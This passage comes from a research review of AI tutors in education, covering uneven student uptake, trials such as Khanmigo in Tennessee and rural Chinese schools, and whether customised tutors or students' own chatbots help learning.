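The test reviews alone could explain that autumn's rise in office-hour visits. The AI policy, marks, retakes and written reflections also all changed at the same time, and there was no control group. Ellis and colleagues don't compare test results with those of earlier classes, so their report can't show whether students learned more.

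Giving exams more weight is unlikely to be enough on its own. The pupils in central China sat closed-book exams every month, and most AI users still rushed their homework. Undergraduates may respond better to a bad mark than 14-year-olds do, or a bad mark may help only if someone goes through it with the student, as staff at Virginia Tech did.

### Who benefits

Average results for an optional tutor can hide a wide gap between students who use it and those who don't. Thirteen of the 25 instructors in the 19-university trial said use was uneven or depended on the context. One said that some students used the AI a lot while the rest used it once, and another found that students ignored it unless they got bonus points for using it.

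Motivated students are often the ones who use AI tutors. K-12 Dive reports that in a Stanford study of an AI reading tutor in primary schools, the pupils who used it were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to use special education services. Oreopoulos and Low mention the "5 percent problem", in which educational software produces its strongest results for a small minority of heavy users.

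Li and colleagues avoided this by comparing whole classes, including students who barely used the AI. That makes their result more useful to a university, but also more surprising. If half the students ignored the tools and gained nothing, the other half would have had to gain about 0.6 SD for the average to be 0.32, and gains that large are rare in education. The true average may be nearer the lower end of the margin of error, or instructors may have improved their courses in other ways while building the tools.

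Timetabling sessions on the software does not ensure that students use the tutor. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, pupils who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy during compulsory remedial sessions. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

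Getting children to use an AI tutor more may not be enough to raise their achievement. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which primary-school pupils used an AI reading platform either alone or with a human tutor in the room. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, the human tutors increased use of the platform but not achievement.

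There is no consistent evidence that well-designed tutors help weaker students most. In rural China, the adaptive software did not help pupils at any starting level, and it may have done less for the middle third than the ordinary software. At Middlebury, the weakest students gained least from ChatGPT. A tutor that waits for questions favours students who know what to ask. Struggling students may need one that steps in after a mistake, as Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' tutor did.

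### Students who choose their own tools

Contractor and Reyes object that trials of restricted or customised tutors are better evidence about those tutors than about the chatbots students use in practice. At home, students often use ChatGPT unsupervised and under deadline, rather than a tutor their teacher has checked.

The 19-university trial is evidence against part of this objection. Its students could use any chatbot they liked at home, and some ignored the course tools, yet average exam scores still rose. A course tutor can therefore help even if students keep using ChatGPT, by giving them a better option for some of their work, such as preparing for an exam.

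But a gain of this kind doesn't show that ordinary chatbots are harmless. Suppose students would average 75 in an exam if nobody had AI, and 70 when they use their own chatbots for homework. Adding a course tutor then raises the average to 73. A trial of the tutor would correctly find a gain of 3 marks, but because students in both groups have their own chatbots, it could not detect that both groups averaged less than they would have without AI.

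Course rules depend less than tutor design on which chatbot students choose, because a supervised test counts the same whichever one a student used the night before. Teachers can also organise how students use an ordinary chatbot. Chen (2026), in *Learning with Machines*, has registered a trial in eight rural middle schools using Doubao, one of the chatbots that pupils in the central Chinese county chose for themselves. Ninth-graders will use it for two hours a day in a fixed sequence that includes a short test before any help, then guided practice that adjusts to their performance. If they learn more than a comparison group that also gets two hours of supervised study a day, the result will support the view that the same chatbot can help or harm depending on how pupils use it.
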